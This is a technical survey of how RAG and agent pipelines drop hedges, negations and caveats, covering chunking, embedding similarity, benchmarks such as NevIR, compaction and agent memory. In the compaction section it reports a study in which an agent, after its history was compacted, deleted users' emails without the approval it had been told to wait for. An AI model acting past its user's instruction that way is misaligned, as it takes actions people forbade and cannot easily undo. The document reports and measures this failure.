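Recent benchmarks suggest that simple splitting is usually good enough for finding answers, but their scoring rules would miss most lost qualifiers. Across the datasets that Śmigielski and colleagues used, fixed-size splitting put a relevant chunk in the top five for 87.7% of questions on average, compared with 89.4% for the best method that finished on every dataset. Caspari and colleagues compared eight methods and found that methods that needed more computation rarely gave consistent gains.

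Śmigielski and colleagues count a chunk as relevant if it overlaps the answer passage at all. Suppose the passage is "It may reduce night-time attacks" and a chunk boundary falls after "may". The next chunk begins "reduce night-time attacks" and still counts as relevant, even though it lacks the "may". Where a dataset has no marked answer passages, they count every chunk from the right document as relevant.

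Caspari and colleagues score whole documents, so a chunk from anywhere in the inhaler paper scores the same as the one with the liver warning. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) is stricter and counts retrieval as successful only if the relevant chunk is among the top k. But if the relevant chunk is the one with the answer, failing to retrieve a caveat three pages later doesn't affect the score.

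Scoring the final answer may not reveal that a qualifier was cut off. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026) measured faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved text supports. The answer "Inhaler X may reduce night-time attacks" would score 100% if the retrieved text contained that sentence, even if splitting had cut off the rest of the report. In their tests on student theses, the scoring model also failed to produce a usable score in 44% of cases.

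A benchmark can detect a lost qualifier if its reference answer includes the qualifier and its scorer checks for the complete answer. De Moura Júnior and colleagues came closer to meeting these conditions by having GPT-4.1 judge whether the retrieved text supported all, some or none of a reference answer. They changed only the splitting and kept the search settings and models fixed. The average completeness score was 58% with LangChain's default splitter and 68% when their software chose a splitting method for each document. Splitting alone can affect whether a model receives all the information required for the answer. However, GPT-4.1 also wrote the reference answers, and its instructions didn't require it to include exceptions or limitations.

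*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) records, before the search begins, whether the correct answer survives splitting into chunks of 80 to 140 tokens. The same check would work for qualifiers, but someone would have to mark them first. The study's software also discards any chunk of 20 tokens or fewer. Without overlap between chunks, only the last chunk of a text can be that short, so the filter removes short endings. The inhaler report ends with a caveat about long-term safety that is about a dozen tokens long, so the filter would discard it if it became its own chunk.

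### The abstract as a chunk

Thelwall points out that copyright and paywalls often prevent language models from accessing the full text of papers. A system that has only a paper's abstract loses every qualifier that appears only in the discussion, as if it had split the paper into chunks and kept only the first. Changing the chunk length or overlap can't recover those qualifiers.

His study used GPT-OSS 120B to rate the strength of claims in about 14,100 articles from eight journals. The model rated claims as stronger in abstracts than in discussions. It also rated the conclusions, and the discussion had the lowest average of the three sections in all six journals outside the humanities and social sciences. The conclusions sometimes scored even higher than the abstract, so a system that added the conclusion to the abstract might still miss the caution in the discussion.

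MDPI publishes all the journals. Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, arguing that what matters here is how a model interprets the text. But the model had the whole article when it rated each section, so the study doesn't show what a model would write from the abstract alone. The ratings also don't explain why the abstracts seemed stronger. The abstracts may have left out caveats that the discussions included, or stated the same claim more firmly.

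## Why similarity search misses negations and hedges

Even if splitting a document preserves every qualifier, the search still has to find the passages that contain them. Dense retrieval compares embeddings, which capture a text's subject far better than whether the text affirms or denies something, or how confidently it does so. A search system can therefore treat "Inhaler X reduces attacks" and "Inhaler X does not reduce attacks" as nearly the same text.

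### Cosine similarity

Many dense retrieval systems compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For embeddings A and B,

cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A · B is the dot product, and ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine equals the dot product. The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) notes that for text embeddings it usually falls between 0 and 1.

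Here is an invented example with embeddings of three numbers:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Inhaler X reduces attacks. | (3, 4, 0) | 1 |
| Inhaler X does not reduce attacks. | (3, 4, 1) | 0.98 |
| People on Inhaler X have fewer attacks. | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |

For the denial, the dot product is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25 and the lengths are 5 and about 5.1, which gives 25/25.5 = 0.98. For the paraphrase it is 24/25 = 0.96. The denial comes out closer because "not" changes one number slightly, while the new wording changes two. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them is reserved for "not".)

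*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) reports how two edits to a sentence affected its similarity to the original in a real embedding model. In a sentence about university grants, "additional funding may be available in Fiscal Year 2001", inserting "not" after "may" gave a similarity of 0.98, while inserting "very well" gave only 0.96. The original and negated sentences don't strictly contradict each other, since both can be true, but a university that read only one would plan differently from a university that read only the other.

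Cao (2025) tested this pattern more widely in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*. He took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used software to negate the first sentence of each. When people had judged the two sentences nearly equivalent, the embeddings placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence in about 23% of cases. The figure was 52% when people had judged the sentences roughly equivalent, with some important information different.

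### Why training puts a claim next to its denial

Developers usually train embedding models on matching pairs of texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, describe a common training objective. For a query q, a matching text p⁺ and non-matching texts p⁻, the model learns to reduce

loss = −log( e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) )

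where sim is cosine similarity. The loss falls as the query gets closer to its match and further from everything else. In the basic version, the non-matching texts are simply the matches of other queries, picked at random.

Suppose that a question about Inhaler X has a similarity of 0.9 to its matching passage and 0.1 to a random passage about tax law. The loss is 0.37. Replacing the tax passage with a denial of the matching passage, with a similarity of 0.88, would raise the loss to 0.68, and training would lower the denial's similarity to the question. But random sampling almost never produces such a pair, so a model can do well in training by recognizing subjects, without learning what "not" does. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that this kind of training separates texts with different content,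 but a claim and its denial have much the same content.

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) adapts a geometric argument from work on image–text models. If a text's embedding has to stay close to the embedding of each thing the text mentions, it ends up roughly equal to their sum. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get similar embeddings, and the sum doesn't show which words a "not" applies to. By this argument, any system that gives each text one embedding and compares embeddings by cosine must confuse some paraphrases with near-copies that have a different meaning, though the argument doesn't predict how many.

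Embeddings may still encode negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in image–text models, adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across phrases. If so, the problem is that the cosine score gives that direction too little weight.

### Two failures that need separate tests

Similarity search places a claim and its denial close together, which helps when a doctor asks whether Inhaler X reduces attacks. A search that finds one will probably find the other, and the language model can read both.

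The closeness between a claim and its denial does harm when a system treats similarity as agreement. For instance, a system that cites the nearest passage as support for a sentence can cite one that denies it. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) reproduces a Google result about what to do when someone has had a seizure. The result listed actions such as holding the person down and putting something in their mouth, but the university web page it drew on had listed these as things not to do.

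Search can also fail by never returning the chunk with the caveat, as could happen with the liver warning. That warning doesn't deny that Inhaler X works, so the search can miss it for reasons unrelated to the word "not". Most available tests measure only whether a system can tell a claim from its denial.

### Ranking two documents that differ in a negation

NevIR, a test by Weller and colleagues, contains 2,556 pairs of passages that are almost identical except for a negation. According to one passage in a pair about coins, steel replaced nickel "except in the United States and Canada". According to the other, it did so throughout the Americas. Each pair comes with two questions, and each question suits only one passage. The questions for the coin pair are which countries replaced nickel and which did not. The question writers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the passages,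 so matching words would not reveal the answer.

The measure is pairwise accuracy, under which a system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions. Random guessing gets each question right half the time, so it scores ½ × ½ = 25%. Three people who each tried ten pairs made no mistakes.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer models. The table gives the lowest and highest pairwise accuracy for each type of system.

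| Type | How it compares texts | Models from 2023 study | Models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Matches weighted words | 2–9% | 10% |
| Dense retrieval | One embedding per text | 7–11% | 7–39% |
| Late interaction | One embedding per token | 13–20% | None |
| Reranker | Processes query and passage together | 22–51% | 32–65% |
| General language model as reranker | Follows a prompt to put passages in order | None | 11–77% |

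A system that ignores negation can score far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it ranks the same passage first for both questions in a pair. It gets one question right and the other wrong, which earns no credit for the pair. The 2% score for plain keyword matching is weak evidence about keyword search in general, because the rules for writing questions removed the words it would have used.

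Late interaction shows how a scoring rule can discard a negation. These systems find the best match in the passage for each query token and add up the similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

If the query is "Inhaler X reduces attacks" and the passage contains "Inhaler X does not reduce attacks", every query word finds a good match. The word "not" is not the best match for any of them, so it has no direct effect on the score. In a sample of cases from one such system, ColBERTv1, Weller and colleagues found that the scoring skipped the negation every time.

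Among the models added in 2025, OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 22.6%, still below chance. The best dense model, GritLM-7B, reached 39%. OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a reranker, scored highest, at 77%. Some of the errors the best models still made involved distinctions such as "formal" and "informal" exhibitions. These models are now old, but the ranking of model types will probably outlast the scores because it reflects how much of the two texts a system compares directly. The types that do best are also the slowest, so they can't replace the first search.

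NevIR gives the system both passages, so it can't show whether a search would have found either one in a large collection. Van den Elsen and colleagues also point out that NevIR has no comparison task without negation. Some of the low scores might therefore come from unfamiliar material rather than negation.

### Kinds of negation

"Not" is only one way to deny something. Petcu and colleagues sort negation into types, which these invented examples illustrate:

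| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Sentential | Inhaler X does **not** help smokers. |
| Exclusion | Inhaler X helps all adults **except** smokers. |
| Affixal | Inhaler X is **in**effective in smokers. |
| Implicit | Inhaler X **failed** to help smokers. |
| Contrasting | Symptoms **worsened** in smokers (against "improved"). |

A language model classified the 225 pairs in one part of NevIR by type of negation. It labeled 79 as sentential ("not", "no"), 54 as affixal ("ineffective") and 44 as implicit ("failed to"), and found no negation in 31. Exclusions were rare. Search systems handled "not" and "no" better than prefixes and implicit negation, so a system that passes a simple test with "not" could still fail on the other two.

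Petcu and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write a more balanced set of test pairs. Exceptions with words like "besides" were the hardest type in this set, which matters for qualifiers because scope restrictions and contraindications are often written as exceptions. But people reached a pairwise accuracy of only 66% on these pairs, so many of them must be ambiguous or faulty. Human annotators disagreed about exceptions more than about any other type, so exceptions might have been hardest because more of them were flawed.

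### Searching for contradicting evidence

In medicine, a search system may need to find studies that contradict a claim. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a public competition, TREC BioGen 2025. Given a sentence from a medical answer, competing systems had to return up to three papers supporting it and up to three contradicting it.

They developed the system on 188 claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts that experts had labelled. They measured its performance by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average score over all claims. A claim scores 1/r if its first correct result is at rank r, so rank 1 scores 1, rank 2 scores 0.5 and rank 10 scores 0.1. A claim with no correct result scores 0.

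| System | MRR, supporting | MRR, contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keyword and dense search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense search with 25 negated queries and a scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

One system searched for papers that contradict a claim by sending queries such as "no effect of..." to a dense index. It scored each candidate by the estimated probability that it contradicted the claim, minus half the estimated probability that it supported the claim, plus a bonus for negation words. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) over 64 contradicted claims was 0.023, which is about what a system would get by ranking a contradicting paper first for one or two claims and finding none for the rest. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to embeddings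 that don't separate negated from plain statements, but they also think the scoring formula suppressed relevant contradictions.

Sahoo and colleagues switched to keyword search, using a standard method called BM25, which scores texts by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. But the improvement on contradictions came from a negation filter. The filter splits the top 1,000 abstracts into sentences, keeps those with one of 23 phrases such as "no evidence of", and passes them to a model that decides whether they contradict the claim. Keyword search scored only 0.109 on contradictions without the filter and 0.750 with it. Dense search with the same filter scored slightly higher, at 0.766. The team chose keyword search for its better overall balance and because a dense index of 30 million papers would have cost too much. A filter of this kind would still discard "Attacks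 increased with Inhaler X", which contradicts the claim without using a negation word.

In the competition itself, which covered those 30 million papers, the system came second among the teams at finding contradictions, with an F1 of 8.57 out of 100, while the best entry scored 15.67. When human assessors checked eight entries under strict rules, three had found no valid contradictions. Finding contradicting studies in a realistic collection is far harder than the development scores suggest.

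Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, offer a larger test, based on lists of small claims that a complete answer to a query should cover. For each claim, a language model wrote a negated version and edited a supporting document to match. One document predicted that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal", and the edited copy had it "often remains elevated". The result was 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. The researchers added the edited copies to the collection and the negated claims to the lists, then compared BM25 with two dense models on two measures:

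- **Subtopic recall at 20** is the share of the listed claims that the top 20 documents cover.
- **α-nDCG at 20** also rewards a system for putting new claims near the top. It halves the credit each time another document covers the same claim, so the credits run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

On average, α-nDCG fell by 17% for BM25 and by 22% and 25% for the dense models. Subtopic recall, which comes closest to measuring the evidence a search never finds, fell by 21% for BM25 and by 23% and 24% for the dense models, so keyword search had little advantage there. Some loss was inevitable, because the lists nearly doubled while the search still returned only 20 documents.

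Abrishamchian and colleagues then compared each original's score with that of its edited copy. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs. The dense models did so in 56% and 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers conclude that BM25 separates the two versions much better. But it does so by scoring the original higher, probably because the edits removed words that matched the query, and this would make the denial harder to find for someone who needed it. With BM25, both versions appeared in the top 1,000 results for only 42% of all pairs, compared with 69% and 66% for the dense models, though BM25 may have found fewer relevant documents overall.

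### Hedges

Far fewer tests have looked at hedges in search. Truong and colleagues used a popular embedding model, before and after retraining it, to compare the sentence "Global warming is real" with three others.

| Compared sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A flat denial ("a hoax") | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| A doubtful version ("not enough evidence") | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| An emphatic version ("no doubt") | 0.78 | 0.85 |

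The original model placed the sentence containing "a hoax" closer to the claim than the one containing "no doubt". After retraining, the "no doubt" sentence was closest to the claim, followed by the doubtful sentence and then the "hoax" sentence.

To build the training data, Truong and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. They combined these into 248,000 triples, each with an original sentence, a hedged version and a negated version. Training pulled the hedged version towards the original and pushed the negated one away. On NevIR, the model's pairwise accuracy rose from 8.1% to 40.6%.

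The method treats a hedged sentence as a match for the plain one, so it trains the model to represent "Inhaler X may reduce attacks" as similar to "Inhaler X reduces attacks". That makes sense for finding relevant text, because a doctor who asks whether the inhaler works should get the hedged finding. But it won't help a search rank a trial report with "may" above a press release without it. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that none of their benchmarks explicitly measures hedging. One benchmark, made from altered biomedical statements, even gives hedged versions the highest target similarity to the originals, so a model scores best on it by treating hedges as unimportant.

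### What better handling of negation costs

Despite its gains, Truong and colleagues' model got worse at general retrieval tasks, where its average score fell from 43.1 to 35.8. The negated training examples seem to have caused the drop. In a smaller set of tests, a model trained only on the hedged versions kept its general retrieval score (48.8, compared with 48.5 before training) but hardly improved on NevIR.

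Training directly on NevIR can do more damage. Petcu and colleagues trained one embedding model on it for 20 passes through the data and measured the model's performance on ordinary web search by MRR over the top ten results.

| Passes | NevIR pairwise accuracy | Web search MRR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 51% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 52% | 0.06 |

The last 14 training passes raised the NevIR score by one point but removed almost two-thirds of the remaining search quality, so stopping earlier is an easy improvement. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the stopping point by both scores, the same model still scored 48.9% on NevIR, with an MRR of 0.20. They also tested whether the skill with negation carried over to ExcluIR, a set of queries with exclusions, such as one for Dutch flowers "besides tulips". Of the four systems they trained, only a reranker improved on one set after training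 on the other.

Ralev and colleagues tested the trade-off more systematically. They trained four embedding models on ordinary questions and passages, with and without additional near-copies that differed in a negation, in word order or in a spatial relation. They measured general search by nDCG at 10, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. Adding the near-copies lowered this score by 8 to 9% in the three smaller models and by 40% in the larger one. It also made the models better at distinguishing texts that differed in a negation or a spatial relation, but the gains for word order were less clear. Because each model had a fixed training time, those given near-copies may have trained less on ordinary questions, which could explain part of the loss in general search.

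Ralev and colleagues suggest leaving the embeddings alone and checking meaning in a later step. For that step, late interaction improved ordinary rankings but gave near-copies almost the same score as true matches. A small model trained on the full grid of similarities between query tokens and passage tokens could tell them apart.

Cao's remedy also leaves the embedding model unchanged. It starts from the fact that cosine similarity is a sum of contributions, one for each position in the embedding. From examples consisting of a text, a paraphrase and a negation, Cao calculates how much each position k favours the paraphrase over the negation. The average, v̄ₖ, determines the position's weight:

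wₖ = e^(a·v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ e^(a·v̄ᵢ)

A larger value of *a* puts more weight on the positions that register negation. Across eight embedding models, the share of cases in which a paraphrase ranked above a negation rose from 77.3% to 81.9%, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. On a harder test that mixed negations with antonyms, training on 200 examples raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, where chance is 33%. These gains fit the idea that embeddings contain information about negation that cosine similarity underuses. A system can switch the weights off for tasks that don't need them. But Cao did not test document search, where the loss in performance may not be as small.

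### Caveats that no negation training brings closer

Pushing denials away from claims could make the denials harder to find. In Truong and colleagues' example, retraining lowered the similarity between "Global warming is a hoax" and the opposite claim from 0.81 to 0.39. Suppose someone searches with one of these claims, and the lowest-scoring passage returned has a similarity of 0.6. The original model would return the claim's denial, but the retrained one would not. The lower score better reflects that the denial doesn't support the claim, but the language model writing the answer would never receive the contrary evidence.

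Training on negation does little to help or hurt retrieval of a caveat like the liver warning. "It should not be given to people with liver disease" does not deny "Inhaler X reduces attacks", and a set of claims and denials does not teach a model that the two belong together. NevIR and the contradiction benchmarks would not measure the loss either, since they test denials and not separate warnings. Subtopic recall could measure it if someone put the liver warning on the list of claims that a complete answer must cover. A system would then have to return the warning to score well, perhaps through a separate search for limits.

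## Losses that build up over repeated summaries

A caveat that the search finds can still be lost later, because many systems summarize more than once. One agent might condense the inhaler trial into notes, a second might merge them with notes on other trials, and a third might write a report from the merged notes. If any of the three drops the word "may", the doctor won't see it.

### A simple survival model

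Suppose each rewrite keeps a qualifier with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rewrites. The chance that the qualifier survives n rewrites is then

P(survives n rewrites) = pⁿ

| p | 1 rewrite | 3 rewrites | 5 rewrites | 10 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A claim with several qualifiers is more likely to lose at least one. The inhaler claim needs at least five: "may", the restriction to adults with mild asthma, the 12-week period, the detail about smokers and the liver warning. If each has a 90% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of the others, the chance that all five survive five rewrites is about 7%.

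The model assumes that p never changes, that a qualifier's history doesn't affect its chance of surviving, and that a lost qualifier never returns. The last assumption is the safest, because a language model that receives only "Inhaler X reduces attacks" can't recover the "may" in the trial report. It might add its own hedge, but that hedge wouldn't carry any information from the report.

### Five paraphrases in a row

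Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own output, for up to five rounds. They compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round. For X-ray sentences, the share that had become more certain kept growing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that had become less certain stayed roughly flat for every model, so the changes in the X-ray sentences were not just random drift.

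Neither pattern fits a constant p. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had a 20% chance of strengthening each X-ray sentence in every round, and no sentence ever shifted back, 67% of the sentences (1 − 0.8⁵) would have been stronger after five rounds. Only 40% were, so under the same assumption the chance must have fallen to about 7% per round after the first.

One likely reason is that models remove some hedges more readily than others. If a model has a 40% chance each round of strengthening each sentence in one half of a collection, and never strengthens the other half, then 20% of all sentences are stronger after one round and 46% after five, which is much closer to the real figure. The hedges most easily lost disappear in the early rounds, so those left are mostly ones that the model tends to keep. The X-ray sample was a mixture of this kind, because half of it was chosen for expressing uncertainty.

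The rounds also weren't independent, because the same model reworded its own output each time, with the same tendencies. This could explain the plateau in the scientific sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest that the steady climb in X-ray text may occur because it has more words that mark certainty or doubt (4.84 per 100 words, against 1.54 in the scientific findings), so a model has more to weaken gradually. They don't claim to have identified the mechanism.

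A more general formula drops the assumption of independence:

P(survives n rewrites) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₂ is the chance that a qualifier which survived the first rewrite also survives the second, and so on. The formula is correct if lost qualifiers stay lost, but using it requires measuring each p, and a test of a single rewrite gives only p₁.

### Compacting an agent's history

An agent that works for hours builds up a history of messages, documents and search results that eventually exceeds the model's input limit. Compaction replaces that history with a shorter summary. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues explain in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code then continue from the summary, and that the next compaction summarizes a history that already contains it. Each round can therefore only discard more. The full history usually remains in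 storage, but going back to it for every question would be slow and expensive. The researchers estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured the loss over three rounds. They scattered 20 project decisions through a simulated 88-turn conversation, stating each once. One decision was to retry failed operations seven times instead of the usual three. The table gives averages over five runs.

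| Compactions | Total shortening | Decisions kept | Survival in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17-fold | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31-fold | 46% | 74% |

This time the simple model overestimates how many decisions survive, predicting 75% after three rounds with a constant p of 0.91. The later rounds lost more decisions even though each one shortened the text by less than half. The first summary could probably save space by cutting small talk, so the second had to cut substance.

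The model carried on confidently after losing the decisions. Zahn and Chana saw a different reaction when they compressed 2,000 drug measurements into a short summary and asked about 20 of them. The model answered eight correctly and replied that it lacked the information for the other 12. A direct question can reveal that a fact is missing, but a reader who doesn't know a limit exists won't ask about it.

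*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such losses. In its opening experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%).

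For the main tests, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 such constraints and built 50 histories, each about 100,000 tokens long, for each of three settings: ordinary chat, tool use and online research. In the standard version, the constraint came at the end of the first user message. A language model then checked whether the compacted summary still contained the constraint. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints. GPT-5.4 mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% in its best case and 6.7% in its worst.

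Those rates look far worse than the 91% that Zahn and Chana found after one round, but the whole conversation in their test was only 23,000 characters long. When Wang and colleagues shortened the tool-use histories to 10,000 tokens, retention rose to about 90%. The summaries stayed about the same length however long the history was, so with longer histories, the constraints and more other material had to fit into the same space.

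Most methods kept a constraint more often if it came late in the history, close to the instruction to summarize. Marking it as important helped somewhat. Repeating it also helped, though the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions. The researchers tested 126 constraints people had written in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Constraints like "Don't act until I tell you to" limit what an agent may do, while qualifiers like "no benefit was seen in smokers" limit what a reader may conclude from a trial. The loss rates for these constraints therefore don't carry over to source qualifiers, but the reason for the loss probably does. Compaction prompts prioritize the goal, the work so far and the next steps, and a summary can describe all of these without the constraint, just as it can report the inhaler's benefit without the liver warning. Constraints and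 qualifiers are also easy to lose because the source may state them only once.

Wang and colleagues used a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to preserve the constraints. It read each user message and copied any constraint to a list, which the system attached to the compacted summary. The list kept 90–95% of the constraints. In a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%.

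In the survival model, a qualifier on such a list has to survive only the extraction, because later rounds don't rewrite the list. Wang and colleagues tested only single compactions, so they haven't shown that this holds over many rounds. Their extractor would also miss the liver warning, because it reads only what the user writes and the warning is in a document.

### Memories that lose their limits

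Some products also give agents a memory that lasts across conversations, by extracting facts from each one and storing them. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two such products, mem0 and LangMem, ten tentative remarks implying that an employee called Alice had become an administrator. Both products stored all ten as plain facts, while a control system that saved the original words stored none that way.

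The wording of the notes then affected later decisions. When a note stated as fact that Alice was an administrator, models deciding on access wrongly approved 81% of requests, which was every request the false claim would have justified. When the note began "rumor has it", four of the five models approved none, so the hedge would have prevented the error in those models if the memory had kept it.

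How often this happens depends on the conversation. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) classified faulty memories by cause. In conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 faulty memories had lost a hedge, a source or another limit on the claim. In business email, only 2 of 29 had, and most were wrong or invented. The samples are small, and Kwon was the only person who labelled the email memories.

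Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a related loss on a larger scale in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. In their example, a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle, and the memory records it as if the user had said so. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, and this kind of error occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination stored no claims from sources without the user's authority. On average, the systems stored 26% of such claims and gave about two-thirds of the stored ones more authority than the source justified.

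Forcing the systems to store the claims raised the error rate to 55.8% of all cases. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut the rate to 9.9%, with almost no loss of claims. So at least in this test, the models could keep these details when told to.

A restored hedge may not last, however. In a pilot for *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), a model put missing hedges back into eight of ten notes, but this changed none of the final results. The model typically added the hedges in brackets, and the next compression removed them. Kwon then compared two ways of writing the same doubt about 60 claims. Under tight word limits, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt 30% of the time when it had its own labelled line, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", and 14% of the time when it was in brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. These rates are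 for a single compression, and even at 56%, few hedges would survive several.

Summaries can also interfere with one another. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that write down general lessons from completed tasks. Across 15 science tasks in sequence, agents that kept updating one set of notes accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast as agents that started fresh notes for each task. Updating tended to remove the conditions under which a lesson applied.

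To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 solve visual puzzles with notes made in different ways.

| How the agent made its notes | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrote earlier notes | 43.2% |
| Only added notes, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added notes, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the original records, with no summarizing | 76.6% |

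Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but forbidding it while leaving the earlier notes visible raised scores by about 7 points, and then hiding those notes raised them by another 20. Old summaries evidently affected how the model wrote new ones, which is direct evidence that the steps are not independent. The scores measure puzzle-solving, though, and losing a condition is only one way notes can go wrong.

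### Which agent introduced the error

Deep research systems split searching, note-taking and writing among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such systems: MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q.

Their method compares each agent's output with what that agent received, not with the original sources. An LLM judge first looks for passages in the input that fully support a sentence. If it finds none, the sentence counts as a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge checks whether the supporting passages had citations and whether the agent carried these over. An agent that faithfully repeats an error in its input passes. To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the method starts with the agent that wrote the report and works backwards until it finds an agent that fails the test.

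The table gives the percentage of sampled outputs with an error, from 20 research questions.

| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy extracts from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | |
| Summarize one document | | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Summarize all documents from a search | 62.0 | | |
| Write research notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Write a chapter | | 61.6 | |
| Assemble the final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

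Agents that handled one document at a time did best in every system. They have fewer ways to go wrong because they can't mix up two studies or attach a finding to the wrong source. An agent that copies extracts also can't reword a hedge, though it can separate a sentence from its context. The comparison isn't controlled, because the agents also ran on different models. The gap between 0.9% and 14.9% for the same task is probably due to the weaker model in TrajectoryKit.

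In AI-Q, the agent that assembled the report made fewer errors than the note-taker but introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final text, partly because many faulty notes never reach a report. The tracing method also tends to raise this share, because it works backward from the final text and stops at the first failure it finds. If the note-taker overstated a finding and the final agent then dropped the citation, the method attributes the error only to the final agent. About 70% of the final agent's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations.

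This method should count changing "may reduce" to "reduces" as a hallucination, if the judge detects the change. It would not count leaving out the liver warning, because it checks only the sentences that an agent wrote. The judge agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the note-taker's summaries in AI-Q with extracts from the original documents, which removed one rewrite. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the final agent not to use uncited information worked about equally well. Both gains are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of three to four points.

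## Measuring what is lost and at which stage

A citation score can rise even when answers keep no more of their sources' qualifiers than before, because it measures only whether sources support what an answer contains. Most other measures have the same limit. They could catch a summary of the inhaler trial that changes "may reduce night-time attacks" to "reduces night-time attacks", but not one that keeps that sentence word for word and leaves out the liver warning.

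| Measure | "May reduce" becomes "reduces" | Liver warning missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge-word count | Detects it | Usually misses it |
| Trained certainty scorer | Often misses it | Misses it |
| Text overlap | Score barely changes | Score falls, as for any missing sentence |
| Automatic entailment | Detects it if the model is sensitive enough | Misses it |
| Splitting the summary into small claims | Detects it if the checking model is sensitive enough | Misses it |
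| Citation support | Detects it if the check is strict | Misses it |
| LLM judge comparing certainty | Usually detects it | Misses it |

Most of these measures check the statements in the summary, so they miss warnings that were left out. To find omissions, an evaluator has to list the qualifiers in the source and look for each one in the summary.

### Hedge counts and trained scorers

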